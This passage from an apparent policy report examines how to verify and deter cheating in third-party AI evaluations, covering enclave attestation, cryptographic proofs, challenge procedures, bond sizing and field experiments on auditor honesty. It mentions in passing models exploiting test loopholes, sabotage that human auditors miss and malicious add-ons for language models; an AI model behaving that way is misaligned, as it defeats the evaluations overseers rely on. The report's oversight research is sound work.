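| Signed log | Nobody has changed the record since its publication | Staff time, very little computing | The evaluator, for the truth of each entry |
| Secure hardware | This model and this test code produced this result | Slower computing, limits on model size | The hardware's maker |
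| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced this output from this input | Enormous amounts of computing | Nobody, for the computation itself |
| Independent parallel runs | Separate testers obtained similar results | Each tester repeats the runs | The testers, not to collude |

**Secure hardware.** Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses one to run tests for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator its encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that ties the result to hashes of the model, code and questions. The attestation goes into a public log.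 Users can later ask for proof that the answers they receive came from the tested model.

Their prototype ran three standard benchmarks on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, using Amazon's enclaves. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, which matches its price for processors without the enclave.

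For a model this small, speed is a bigger obstacle than price. At these rates, a 10-million-token test would cost about $580 in the enclave, negligible beside a $300,000 evaluation. But at 1.84 tokens a second, one machine would need about two months, compared with 14 hours on the graphics processor. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, and the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. They expect enclaves on graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times, but have not built one.

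The method requires readers to trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, instead of the evaluator. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure hardware, for example by observing its side effects or interfering with its memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

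*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports what it calls the first live deployment of such a system, which tested Google DeepMind's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark with AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, and on a private set of prompts with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The system hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from the developer. Ordinary commercial services are further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signs evaluation results. It classified attestable evaluation as still needing research and development.

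A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. The reader would not have to trust the developer, the evaluator or a chip maker for that calculation.

Proving answers takes too long for most evaluations. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a leading system, would need about 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving 313 such answers one after another would take more than 15 years, and the most capable models are much larger.

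*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is faster than a full proof but less certain. The computer running the model commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then opens only those along selected paths through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. Because the method is essentially random re-checking inside a single calculation, it can miss a fault that a full proof would catch.

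If three evaluators run the same registered test separately, as in TRUST, one of them can't easily falsify the result alone, but the testing costs three times as much. Small frauds can still go undetected because honest scores also vary. If all three evaluators access the model through the developer's servers, the developer can deceive them all by substituting a better-behaved model.

None of these methods can show that the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability. If a weak prompt produced a low score, an enclave's attestation of that result would still be valid.

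Secure hardware looks like the most useful addition for question-and-answer tests. Agent evaluations need tools, network access and long sessions, which are harder to support inside an enclave, so for now they probably have to rely on signed logs and repeated runs.

### Keeping the questions and the model secret

Overseers want to see everything, but a test becomes less useful as more people see it, because a developer that obtains the questions can train its next model on them. Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests may also contain instructions for causing harm.

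Publishing hashes reveals very little as long as the evaluator adds the random numbers. The leaks come from running the test and opening the records. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read every question. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a question used on one model may end up in the training data for the same company's next model. Their fairest option is to test all the models at once on new questions and then retire them, but this makes developers wait and requires a constant supply of new tests. The prototype mostly scores models on request, despite some leakage.

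Publishing a sample also uses up questions. If an overseer published 20 of a benchmark's 313 questions after every evaluation, the benchmark would run out after about 15 evaluations. The overseer could instead inspect the sample privately and publish only its conclusion, but readers would then have to trust the overseer, which may have its own reasons to skip the work. Publishing the full test when it is retired is a good solution for an old general-knowledge test, but probably never will be for a test about biological weapons.

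Enclaves protect both sides, but the design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only one combined result. An overseer who receives only a score can't read transcripts to see whether the model exploited a loophole or whether the evaluator's scoring code discarded inconvenient answers. The evaluator could put an automated transcript reviewer inside the enclave, or the enclave could encrypt the transcripts so that only the overseer can open them. Either would preserve more evidence than a score alone, though each gives someone another opportunity to leak secrets.

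### The effect on the honesty condition

In the running example, an evaluator gains $300,000 by cheating, and overseers penalise one honest evaluator in fifty. Suppose that an overseer re-checks 60% of evaluations. With ordinary records, a re-check exposes a fault 55% of the time and 75% of findings survive an appeal, so p_d is about 0.25. Suppose bound records raise these figures to 90% and 93%. Then p_d is about 0.50, and the smallest loss that deters cheating falls from about $1.30 million to

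$300,000 / (0.50 − 0.02) = $625,000

The overseer could not deter an evaluator with $800,000 to lose before, but that evaluator would now do better to work honestly. The increase in p_d is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much binding raises it in AI evaluation. Any p_d above 0.395 would be enough to deter this evaluator.

Binding can also reduce the gain from cheating, because a convincing forgery takes more work. If faking a consistent set of transcripts and log entries cost $50,000, the gain would fall to $250,000, and the smallest loss that would deter cheating would fall to about $520,000.

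Good records also protect honest evaluators. Suppose an overseer repeats a test and gets a lower score. The evaluator can use its log to show that it tested an earlier model version, or that it excluded six crashed runs under a rule it had registered in advance. The overseer can then re-score the saved answers instead of running the model again. If good records halved p_f to 0.01, the smallest loss that deters cheating would fall only slightly, to about $612,000, while the largest loss an honest evaluator would accept would double from $10 million to $20 million.

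*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) uses a computer's security chip to tie each outcome to the state of the system that produced it. Even with such a record, an overseer has to allow for honest re-runs that disagree. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which covers hardware benchmarks, sets its tolerance so that ordinary rounding differences pass and real errors do not. It also cites findings that roughly one processor core in a thousand gives wrong results without reporting an error, and an honest evaluator could unknowingly use such a core.

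Penalising every missing entry could undo this protection. Suppose logging software loses an entry in 5% of honest evaluations and the overseer re-checks 60% of evaluations. The penalties for these gaps add 0.03 to p_f, for a total of 0.05. The smallest loss that deters cheating rises to about $667,000, and the largest loss an honest evaluator will accept falls to $4 million. Overseers should therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate and let evaluators record logging faults when they happen.

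The $625,000 figure applies only to misconduct that binding helps to expose. An evaluator that can no longer delete runs safely may turn to weak elicitation instead. Suppose this saves $80,000 and brings the same $120,000 in further business, and overseers penalise it 15% of the time. The smallest deterrent loss is then $200,000 / (0.15 − 0.02), or about $1.54 million, nearly twice what this evaluator has. To deter weak elicitation, an overseer would also need to judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough, and that may be open to dispute even with a complete and truthful log.

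## Dispute procedures and their tests in simulation

An evaluator accused of weak elicitation may reply that its prompts were reasonable, and it may be right. A dispute procedure lets both sides argue their case before a penalty becomes final. It can also let outsiders challenge a report the overseer never selected for a re-check. It therefore affects both the detection probability and the false-penalty probability.

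### A dispute from notice to penalty

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed all 313 of its attack tasks. A month later, a university security group gets the released model to complete task 212 on the first attempt. The group sends the overseer a notice that names the claim it disputes and describes its evidence, since a general complaint that the report looks superficial would not be enough.

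The overseer accepts notices only for a fixed period after publication, called the challenge window, and holds the evaluator's fee and bond until it closes. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding a particular fault each week, they have a 34% chance of finding it in a four-week window and about a 94% chance in a 26-week window. But if tying up money costs 10% a year, holding an $800,000 bond for 26 weeks costs the evaluator $40,000. The report has to be public during the window so that outsiders can challenge it.

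With its notice, the group pays a deposit that it loses if the challenge fails. The evaluator then discloses its records of task 212, and the published Merkle root shows that nobody has changed them since the test. Next, the two sides narrow the dispute to the grade, which the scoring program recorded as a failure. They agree on the test plan, the model version, the prompt and the transcript, in which the model reaches the target file by a route the task's author had not foreseen. The overseer must decide whether the registered rules counted that route as a success.

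The decision may correct the report without convicting the evaluator. If ambiguous rules led the evaluator to make an honest error, the overseer publishes a correction and returns the bond. If someone at the evaluator changed the grade by hand after the run, the evaluator concealed a result and faces a penalty. The challenger should earn a reward in either case, because paying only for convictions would encourage challengers to allege misconduct whenever they find a mistake.

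Either side can then appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. The overseer should publish the correction immediately, since readers are relying on the report. It should collect the penalty only after the appeal, because a small nonprofit that pays earlier might close before it can be refunded.

### When a challenge is worth filing

Let q be the challenger's chance of winning. Filing pays on average when

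q × reward − (1 − q) × deposit − cost > 0

which rearranges to

q > (deposit + cost) / (reward + deposit)

With a $50,000 reward, a $10,000 deposit and $8,000 of preparation, a challenge is profitable on average only if the challenger expects to win more than 18,000 / 60,000 = 30% of the time. Without the deposit, the threshold would be 16%. A challenger with a 20% chance of winning would then gain $2,000 on average, and evaluators would have to answer many challenges, most of which would fail. With the deposit, that challenger loses $6,000 on average, while one with a 40% chance still gains $6,000.

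The 30% threshold assumes that the challenger can easily afford to lose. Suppose a small research group has $30,000 and values money logarithmically, like the risk-averse evaluator in the earlier example. It needs a 51% chance of winning to make filing worthwhile, because losing would cost it more than half of its money. A student with $15,000 cannot file. An overseer could waive the deposit for challengers who submit evidence that is quick to check, such as a transcript that contradicts a specific claim.

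Rich challengers create the opposite problem. Keeping an unfavourable report in doubt for a few months might be worth $100,000 to a developer. The developer would then file a hopeless challenge and treat the $18,000 as a business expense. A deposit of more than $92,000 would deter this but also raise the threshold for everyone else to about 70%. The overseer would do better to dismiss hopeless challenges early and make a developer that loses pay the evaluator's costs.

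### What an appeal does to the example

With bound records, overseers in the running example penalise half of all cheats and one honest evaluator in fifty. These figures already allow for findings that fail on a first appeal. Suppose the overseer adds a final appeal to an outside panel, which frees three quarters of the wrongly penalised evaluators and one tenth of the guilty ones:

p_d = 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45

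p_f = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

The smallest loss that deters cheating rises from $625,000 to $300,000 / (0.45 − 0.005), or about $674,000. The largest loss an honest evaluator will accept rises from $10 million to $200,000 / 0.005 = $40 million. An evaluator with $800,000 to lose would still do better to work honestly, and cheating would become profitable for it only if the panel cleared more than 24% of guilty evaluators.

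Appeals strengthen deterrence only if wrongful penalties were common enough beforehand. Here the panel lowers p_d by 0.05 but p_f by only 0.015, so the gap between them shrinks. If overseers had wrongly penalised one honest evaluator in ten, the panel would lower p_f by 0.075. The gap would then widen from 0.40 to 0.425, and the smallest loss that deters cheating would fall from $750,000 to about $706,000. The panel leaves the gap unchanged when p_f starts at about 0.067.

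Requiring a deposit could discourage guilty evaluators from appealing. With $800,000 at stake, an appeal is worth $600,000 on average to a wrongly penalised evaluator and $80,000 to a guilty one. If appellants had to deposit $100,000 and lost it when they failed, a guilty evaluator would lose $10,000 on average by appealing. It would therefore accept the penalty, p_d would stay at 0.50, and the smallest deterrent loss would be about $606,000. This works only if evaluators know their chances of winning and have another $100,000 to deposit.

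### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

Designers of protocols for outsourced computing have worked out similar conditions and tested parts of their designs. In *TAO*, a customer pays a supplier to run a neural network. The supplier posts a hash of the input and output, and the result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period. A challenger repeats the computation and compares the answers. Honest results can differ slightly because processors round numbers differently, so the protocol sets a tolerance for each operation, based on honest runs on four types of graphics processor.

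If the answers differ by more than the tolerance, the two sides play a narrowing game. The networks tested consist of 1,000 to 5,000 operations in a fixed order. The supplier divides them into blocks and commits to the values entering and leaving each block. The challenger picks the first block whose output is out of tolerance, and so accepts everything before it. The supplier then divides that block, and the process repeats until one operation is left. Whoever misses a deadline loses the round.

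In tests on the language model BERT-large, the game took about 11 rounds when the supplier split each block in two and about three when it split each block into twelve or more. Across four models, the challenger's computation during a dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once.

A check against a wide mathematical error bound can settle the last operation. If the supplier's answer falls within that bound, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the answer is also within the narrower measured tolerance. The researchers attacked both checks by searching for small alterations that would change a model's answer while staying within the limit. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerance, but up to 2.4% succeeded against the mathematical bound on one language model. The full procedure raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which is compatible with a true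 dispute rate of up to about 0.3%.

*TAO* derives the financial conditions for participation and honesty, treating the cost saved as the gain from cheating. If checks and challenges together cover 5% of results and rarely miss cheating, the penalty has to be about 20 times the saving to make cheating unprofitable. The formula omits bribes and repeat business, which could make up most of an AI evaluator's gain from cheating.

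Its rule for challengers is too optimistic. It requires the challenger's share of the penalty to cover the cost of one challenge, including repeating the computation. That is enough for a challenger who already knows the result is false, but the verifier's dilemma remains for one who has to check results to find out. If one result in a hundred is false and repeating a computation costs $100, a challenger spends about $10,000 to find each fraud. A challenger who receives half the penalty would then need penalties of at least $20,000, compared with about $200 under the rule.

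The protocol also assumes that most committee members are honest, but the way it pays them may encourage dishonesty. The paper describes their pay as fixed, yet its formula for random audits gives them a share of the penalty if they convict and a user fee if they acquit. Unless the two amounts are equal, members have a financial interest in the verdict.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) avoids tolerances by making honest runs match exactly. Operators on its platform run language models with the processor type, software and random seed fixed. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same processor type, every output matched bit for bit. Runs on an older processor type never matched these outputs, so an overseer using the wrong hardware would convict every honest operator.

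Their platform has two kinds of check. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen nodes recompute a result, but they cannot impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a committee recomputes it inside secure hardware, and the operator loses its deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm its output. Light audits deter cheating only if someone follows them up with a full challenge. Overseers of AI evaluators could likewise run light routine checks and open a formal case when they find a problem.

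The two-thirds rule puts the burden of proof on the operator, who needs six votes from a nine-member committee to be cleared. Suppose each member is honest with probability 0.8, and the dishonest ones all vote against an honest operator. The operator would then be convicted 8.6% of the time. If six votes were needed to convict instead, that would fall to 0.3%, but a guilty operator with the dishonest members' support would escape 8.6% of the time, up from 0.3%. Requiring six votes to convict looks better for AI evaluators, because a small fall in detection raises the required penalty only slightly, while frequent false convictions would drive honest evaluators away.

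Alves and colleagues give two different thresholds for deterrence. Their formula assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain from cheating, G, so the chance of a successful challenge must exceed G / (G + penalty). The caption of their payoff diagram gives G / penalty, which is correct when the cheat keeps the gain. With a gain of $300,000 and a penalty of $800,000, the thresholds are 27% and 37.5%. The platform also depends on honest verifiers owning at least two thirds of the verifiers' deposits, and on the secure hardware working as intended. The deterrence result comes from a calculation, not from the experiments, which tested whether outputs matched.

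### Fees, bonds and false rejections

A supplier that loses its fee as well as its deposit needs a smaller deposit. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, include the fee in a protocol for checking outsourced training. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training and compares the results with the supplier's, allowing for differences seen in honest runs on a range of processors. If any interval fails, the supplier loses both fee and deposit. Honest training pays better when

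(detection − false rejection) × (fee + deposit) > cost saved + (1 − detection) × private benefit

As in the honesty condition, no deposit is large enough unless detection is more likely than false rejection. The private benefit counts only when the supplier escapes detection. In the running example, before the final appeal, the right-hand side is $180,000 + 0.5 × $120,000 = $240,000. Dividing by 0.48 gives $500,000, which equals the evaluator's fee, so any bond on top of the fee would be enough. The threshold is lower than the earlier $625,000 because an exposed evaluator here also loses the $120,000 of further business. This works only if the overseer holds the fee, since a developer that likes the report might pay the evaluator anyway.

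Su and colleagues measured false rejections on four models. After a short calibration, at most 0.433% of 3,000 later honest steps fell outside the measured limits. They widened the limits threefold for actual use, but up to 1.1% of honest intervals still failed when they applied limits calibrated on one dataset to another.

The payment rule uses 0.5% as a conservative figure for the share of honest training jobs that fail. That could be too low, because one failed interval fails the whole job. If 1.1% of honest intervals fail and the committee opens ten per job, about 10% of honest jobs fail. An overseer that opens 20 log entries and penalises an evaluator for a single mismatch would have the same problem.

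The protocol caught every instance of the shortcuts Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping part of the data or training at lower precision. They derive the payment rule mathematically and say mechanism design is not their main contribution. They assume that most committee members are honest, that the limits come from an honest calibration and that suppliers cannot predict which intervals the committee will open.

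Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, derive the size of the bond from the rate of checking. Their framework divides revenue from AI-generated images among the people who contributed data, models and prompts, and it relies on outside companies to do the computing. In this report's terms, and with G in place of the cost saved, their condition is

bond > (G / audit rate − fee − value of future business lost) / share of the bond forfeited

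The table applies it to the running example, with the whole bond forfeited.

| Share of evaluations checked | Minimum bond, with no future business at stake | Minimum bond, with $1 million of future business at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | None |
| 25% | $700,000 | None |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 5% | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |

Cutting the rate of checking from 50% to 25% multiplies the required bond by seven, because the fee stays the same and the bond has to provide all of the extra deterrence. If the overseer could take only half of a bond, every required bond would double.

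These bonds are too small for real evaluators, because Shi and colleagues assume that checks always catch cheating and never fail honest work. They also claim that reputation can replace the bond once the future revenue at stake is at least as large as the cost saved by cheating. Their own formula contradicts this when checks are rare. If the audit rate is 10%, and the cost saved and the future revenue at stake are each 36% of the fee, the bond still has to be 2.24 times the fee.

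### Paying auditors to agree

Repeating a computation shows whether its output was right, but no such test shows whether an add-on for a language model is malicious. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* therefore has auditors vote on whether an add-on is malicious. Its system, SIGIL, pays those who vote with the majority and fines the others twice the base reward.

The paper models one round as a game between a developer and an auditor, and concludes that truthful voting is the only equilibrium. The proof assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. If they all voted the same wrong way, the system would reward the twentieth for joining them and fine it for telling the truth. The proof also leaves out the cost of examining an add-on, so it shows that an auditor who knows the answer should report it, but not that an auditor should do the work to find it.

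A simulation had 20 auditors, 15 honest and 5 malicious, over 600 rounds, with five voting in each round. Each auditor started with 100 tokens, gained 0.56 for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for a wrong one. Auditors who always voted honestly finished with about 189 tokens, and those who were right 80% of the time finished with about 148. Malicious auditors who were right 30% of the time lost all their tokens, and a stealthier group that cheated in half of its votes fell to about 35.

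Most of this follows from the payments, since any auditor that is right more than two thirds of the time gains tokens on average. A lazy auditor may do this without reading anything. The researchers' collection of 1,079 add-ons contained 779 malicious ones, so on a similar mix, an auditor that always voted "unsafe" would be right 72% of the time and make a small profit. The simulation did not include such an auditor, although careless work is at least as likely as malice among AI evaluators.

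SIGIL also lets outsiders request a second audit of an approved add-on. If the second audit overturns the approval, the auditors who approved the add-on pay fines, and the challenger receives 30% of the total. If it confirms the approval, the challenger pays for the audit. With the simulation's figures and five approving auditors, a successful challenger would receive 1.68 tokens. If the second audit cost as much as the first, an unsuccessful challenger would pay 2.8 tokens. A challenger would need more than a 62.5% chance of winning to expect a profit, even if gathering the evidence cost nothing, so many well-founded suspicions would go unreported.

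### Disputes about judgement

Overseers of AI evaluators could use these methods to settle disputes about the record. Software can show that a hash doesn't match, that a registered run is missing or that the saved answers produce a different score. Repeating a test is harder. The method in *TAO* requires someone who can run the same model again, and the paper recommends it for open models or settings where authorised verifiers have access. A developer may refuse that access or may have withdrawn the tested version.

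Many disputes about evaluations would concern questions of judgement, such as whether the prompts were good enough, whether a half-completed attack shows a dangerous capability, or whether "no evidence of risk" was a fair summary. An evaluator and a challenger can agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about these questions.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. This limited right of reply would catch some honest mistakes before publication, but a developer has little reason to point out errors in its favour, so outsiders also need a way to challenge a report. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. This body could appoint the people who decide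 disputes over matters of judgement.

Those people would probably be a panel of experts. Suppose five experts hear a case of alleged weak elicitation, and each independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Under majority rule, the panel convicts 84% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent. If conviction takes four votes, the panel convicts 53% of the guilty and 3% of the innocent.

Suppose such a panel reviews half of all evaluations, and weak elicitation gains the evaluator $200,000, as in the earlier example. The voting rule then makes a large difference to deterrence.

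| Votes needed to convict | p_d | p_f | Smallest deterrent loss | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | $594,000 | $2.5 million |
| 4 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.015 | $804,000 | $13 million |

Requiring four votes protects honest evaluators much better, but the required loss is then slightly more than an evaluator with $800,000 can pay. The calculation also depends on experts being independent and better than chance. Experts who trained together may make the same mistakes, and a larger panel wouldn't correct them. If each expert does no better than a coin toss, a majority vote doesn't either. Shenoy and colleagues found human auditors unreliable at spotting sabotage, so an overseer should test its experts on cases with known answers before letting them impose penalties.

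Private arbitration, in which the two parties choose someone to decide, is often quicker than a court. It suits a quarrel between a developer and an evaluator over payment or access. It is less suitable when the complaint is that a report was too favourable, because both parties may prefer a lenient arbitrator. The overseer could instead choose a panel of arbitrators by lot and publish their reasons for each decision. Conflicts of interest would still be common, because the field is so small that many available experts are colleagues or competitors of the accused.

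When a panel is divided, the overseer can order another test and publish both opinions without penalising anyone. The test may settle the technical question, and the absence of a penalty protects an evaluator that made a defensible choice.

Evaluators can also settle some questions of judgement before testing starts. For example, an evaluator could register a rule to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score. Experts can debate whether that rule is strict enough before anyone knows whose interests the result will favour. If someone later accuses the evaluator of stopping too early, the overseer can check the log to see whether it followed the rule.

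## Experiments on auditors' incentives

Most of the mechanisms described so far exist only on paper or in software tests. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat offers a closer parallel to AI evaluation, because industrial plants paid private firms to inspect them and report to a regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that changed the auditors' incentives and measured how honestly they reported.

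### Pollution audits before the experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator thought the audit reports too unreliable to use, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

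Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. An honest auditor would have lost about 16,000 rupees on such a job, so the market failed the participation condition even if nobody penalised honest work. Many auditors presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

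### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system made four changes, each affecting a different part of the honesty condition.

| | Old system | New system | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
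| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | Lowers G, because leniency no longer wins work |
| Fee | The plant pays, on average 24,000 rupees | A central pool pays 45,000 rupees | Lowers G, because the fee no longer depends on the report; makes honest work affordable; raises L, because the work is worth keeping |
| Checks | Very few | Surprise back-checks of 20% of readings | Raises p_d |
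| Accuracy pay | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, from the second year | Raises L |

In a back-check, staff from an engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew the back-check rate was 20% but not which plants the colleges would visit. If the colleges selected each plant independently, an auditor that invented readings at ten plants had about an 89% chance of a back-check at one or more of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). At the 2% rate that Raza and colleagues suggest for AI evaluations, the chance would have been about 18%.

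In the first year, the rules set no penalty for a bad back-check, though auditors may have feared losing the work. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Because pay depended on rank, a quarter of the auditors would have received the lowest rate even if all of them had been honest. That rate was less than the cost of auditing a textile plant, so honest auditors could have lost money on those audits.

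### What happened to the reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants. They did not warn the auditors or use the results to set the auditors' pay. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

Auditors in the control group cheated by reporting levels of airborne particles just under the legal limit. They put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where back-checks found only 19%. They put 7% of readings above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. A reading just inside the limit attracts little attention from a regulator, and inventing one costs less than measuring.

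Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Each plant had about seven pollutant readings, so the share of plants with at least one false reading was presumably higher. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of airborne particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some misreporting remained.

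Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore cannot fully explain the reform's effect. An evaluator's good record under one type of contract may be poor evidence of how it will behave under another. The direct comparison with back-checks, which covered far fewer readings, also suggested that these firms had become more accurate, but that result could have been due to chance.

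Plants under the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few control plants with extreme readings accounted for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

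The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from an honest audit report than the worst polluters did.

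Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, a figure based mostly on assumptions about the damage pollution does. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief on how the study influenced policy, the researchers later promoted the study's findings within Indian government agencies and with the US Environmental Protection Agency.

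### Which change did the work

Every plant under the new system received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have meant dividing 473 plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few for reliable estimates.

Even a much larger experiment might not have shown that each part contributed a fixed share of the effect, because the parts depend on one another. A larger loss deters nobody if cheats are never caught. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. And if auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old fee, honest ones would still have lost money.

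The effect of the accuracy pay can be partly separated from that of the other changes because the pay started a year later. During the first year, reported pollution was already higher at plants under the new system than at control plants, but it was falling, perhaps because the plants were reducing their emissions. At the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for the earlier trends. The paper presents this as evidence that the accuracy pay made reports more truthful.

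That interpretation assumes that nothing else changed, but the researchers also showed auditors how the pay formula would have scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have become more honest because they saw that someone was comparing their numbers with the back-checks. If so, part of the jump came from a higher perceived p_d.

The paper's cost figures suggest that accuracy pay could not have deterred invented readings on its own. Taking real measurements instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant. Inventing them could reduce its pay by at most 17,500 rupees, from the highest rate of 52,500 to the lowest of 35,000. An auditor that invented everything would therefore have been at least 8,500 rupees better off per plant. An auditor that worked honestly must have had another reason, such as fear of losing its certification or a sense of duty. Accuracy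 pay was better suited to deterring auditors that took real samples and then altered the results, since altering them saved no money.

There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks had a separate effect. In the final round, audit firms with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at control plants, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

### Choosing the auditor in the laboratory

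A laboratory experiment can change who hires the auditor while holding everything else constant. In *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire auditors. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had that power.

The experiment supports the first change in Gujarat, since taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party lowered the gain from cheating. But participants in a laboratory market play for small sums and have no careers to protect, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Investors in such a market also want accurate information, whereas a public body that chose AI evaluators might have other priorities, such as keeping a domestic developer competitive.

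### More audits of village roads

Other field experiments come closer to isolating the effects of detection or punishment. Their subjects were village officials, factories and parents rather than auditors, so they show how people respond to checks and penalties in general.

The largest change in the chance of an audit was in Indonesia, where Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Officials in some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the other villages, the chance was about 4%. Engineers working for Olken then dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and combined this with local prices and wages to calculate what the road should have cost.

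Missing spending, the gap between the reported cost and the engineers' estimate, fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. Most estimates put the effect at about eight percentage points, though one was below five. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already received an earlier audit did no better than those still waiting for one. Missing spending therefore seems to have fallen because the threat of an audit deterred theft, rather than because of any corrections the auditors ordered.

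Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found irregularities in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a contract awarded without written bids. They had enough evidence for a prosecution in very few cases, if any. In the honesty condition, the chance of selection rose from 4% to 100%, but p_d rose by much less because few findings could support a penalty.

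Penalising every irregularity would not have solved this, because nearly every village had one. Officials who stole nothing would often have been penalised along with the thieves, so p_f would have been almost as high as p_d.

Besides prosecution, officials risked embarrassment and the village head risked losing votes, because auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, only about 6% of spending was missing. Olken did not assign the election dates at random, but the result fits the prediction that audits deter more when the person audited has more to lose.

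Some of the corruption may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism, though officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. Hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on total missing spending. They reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to recover, but not missing materials, whose loss was spread over everyone who used the road. Without a reward, outsiders would probably also do little to challenge AI evaluations, because each challenger would take on the work and expense while all readers shared the benefit.

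Anonymous comment forms reduced the amount of missing money only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable, although more money was missing. The heads had probably given the forms to villagers who supported the project. A complaints system for AI evaluations could fail in the same way if developers or evaluators decided who received the information needed to complain.

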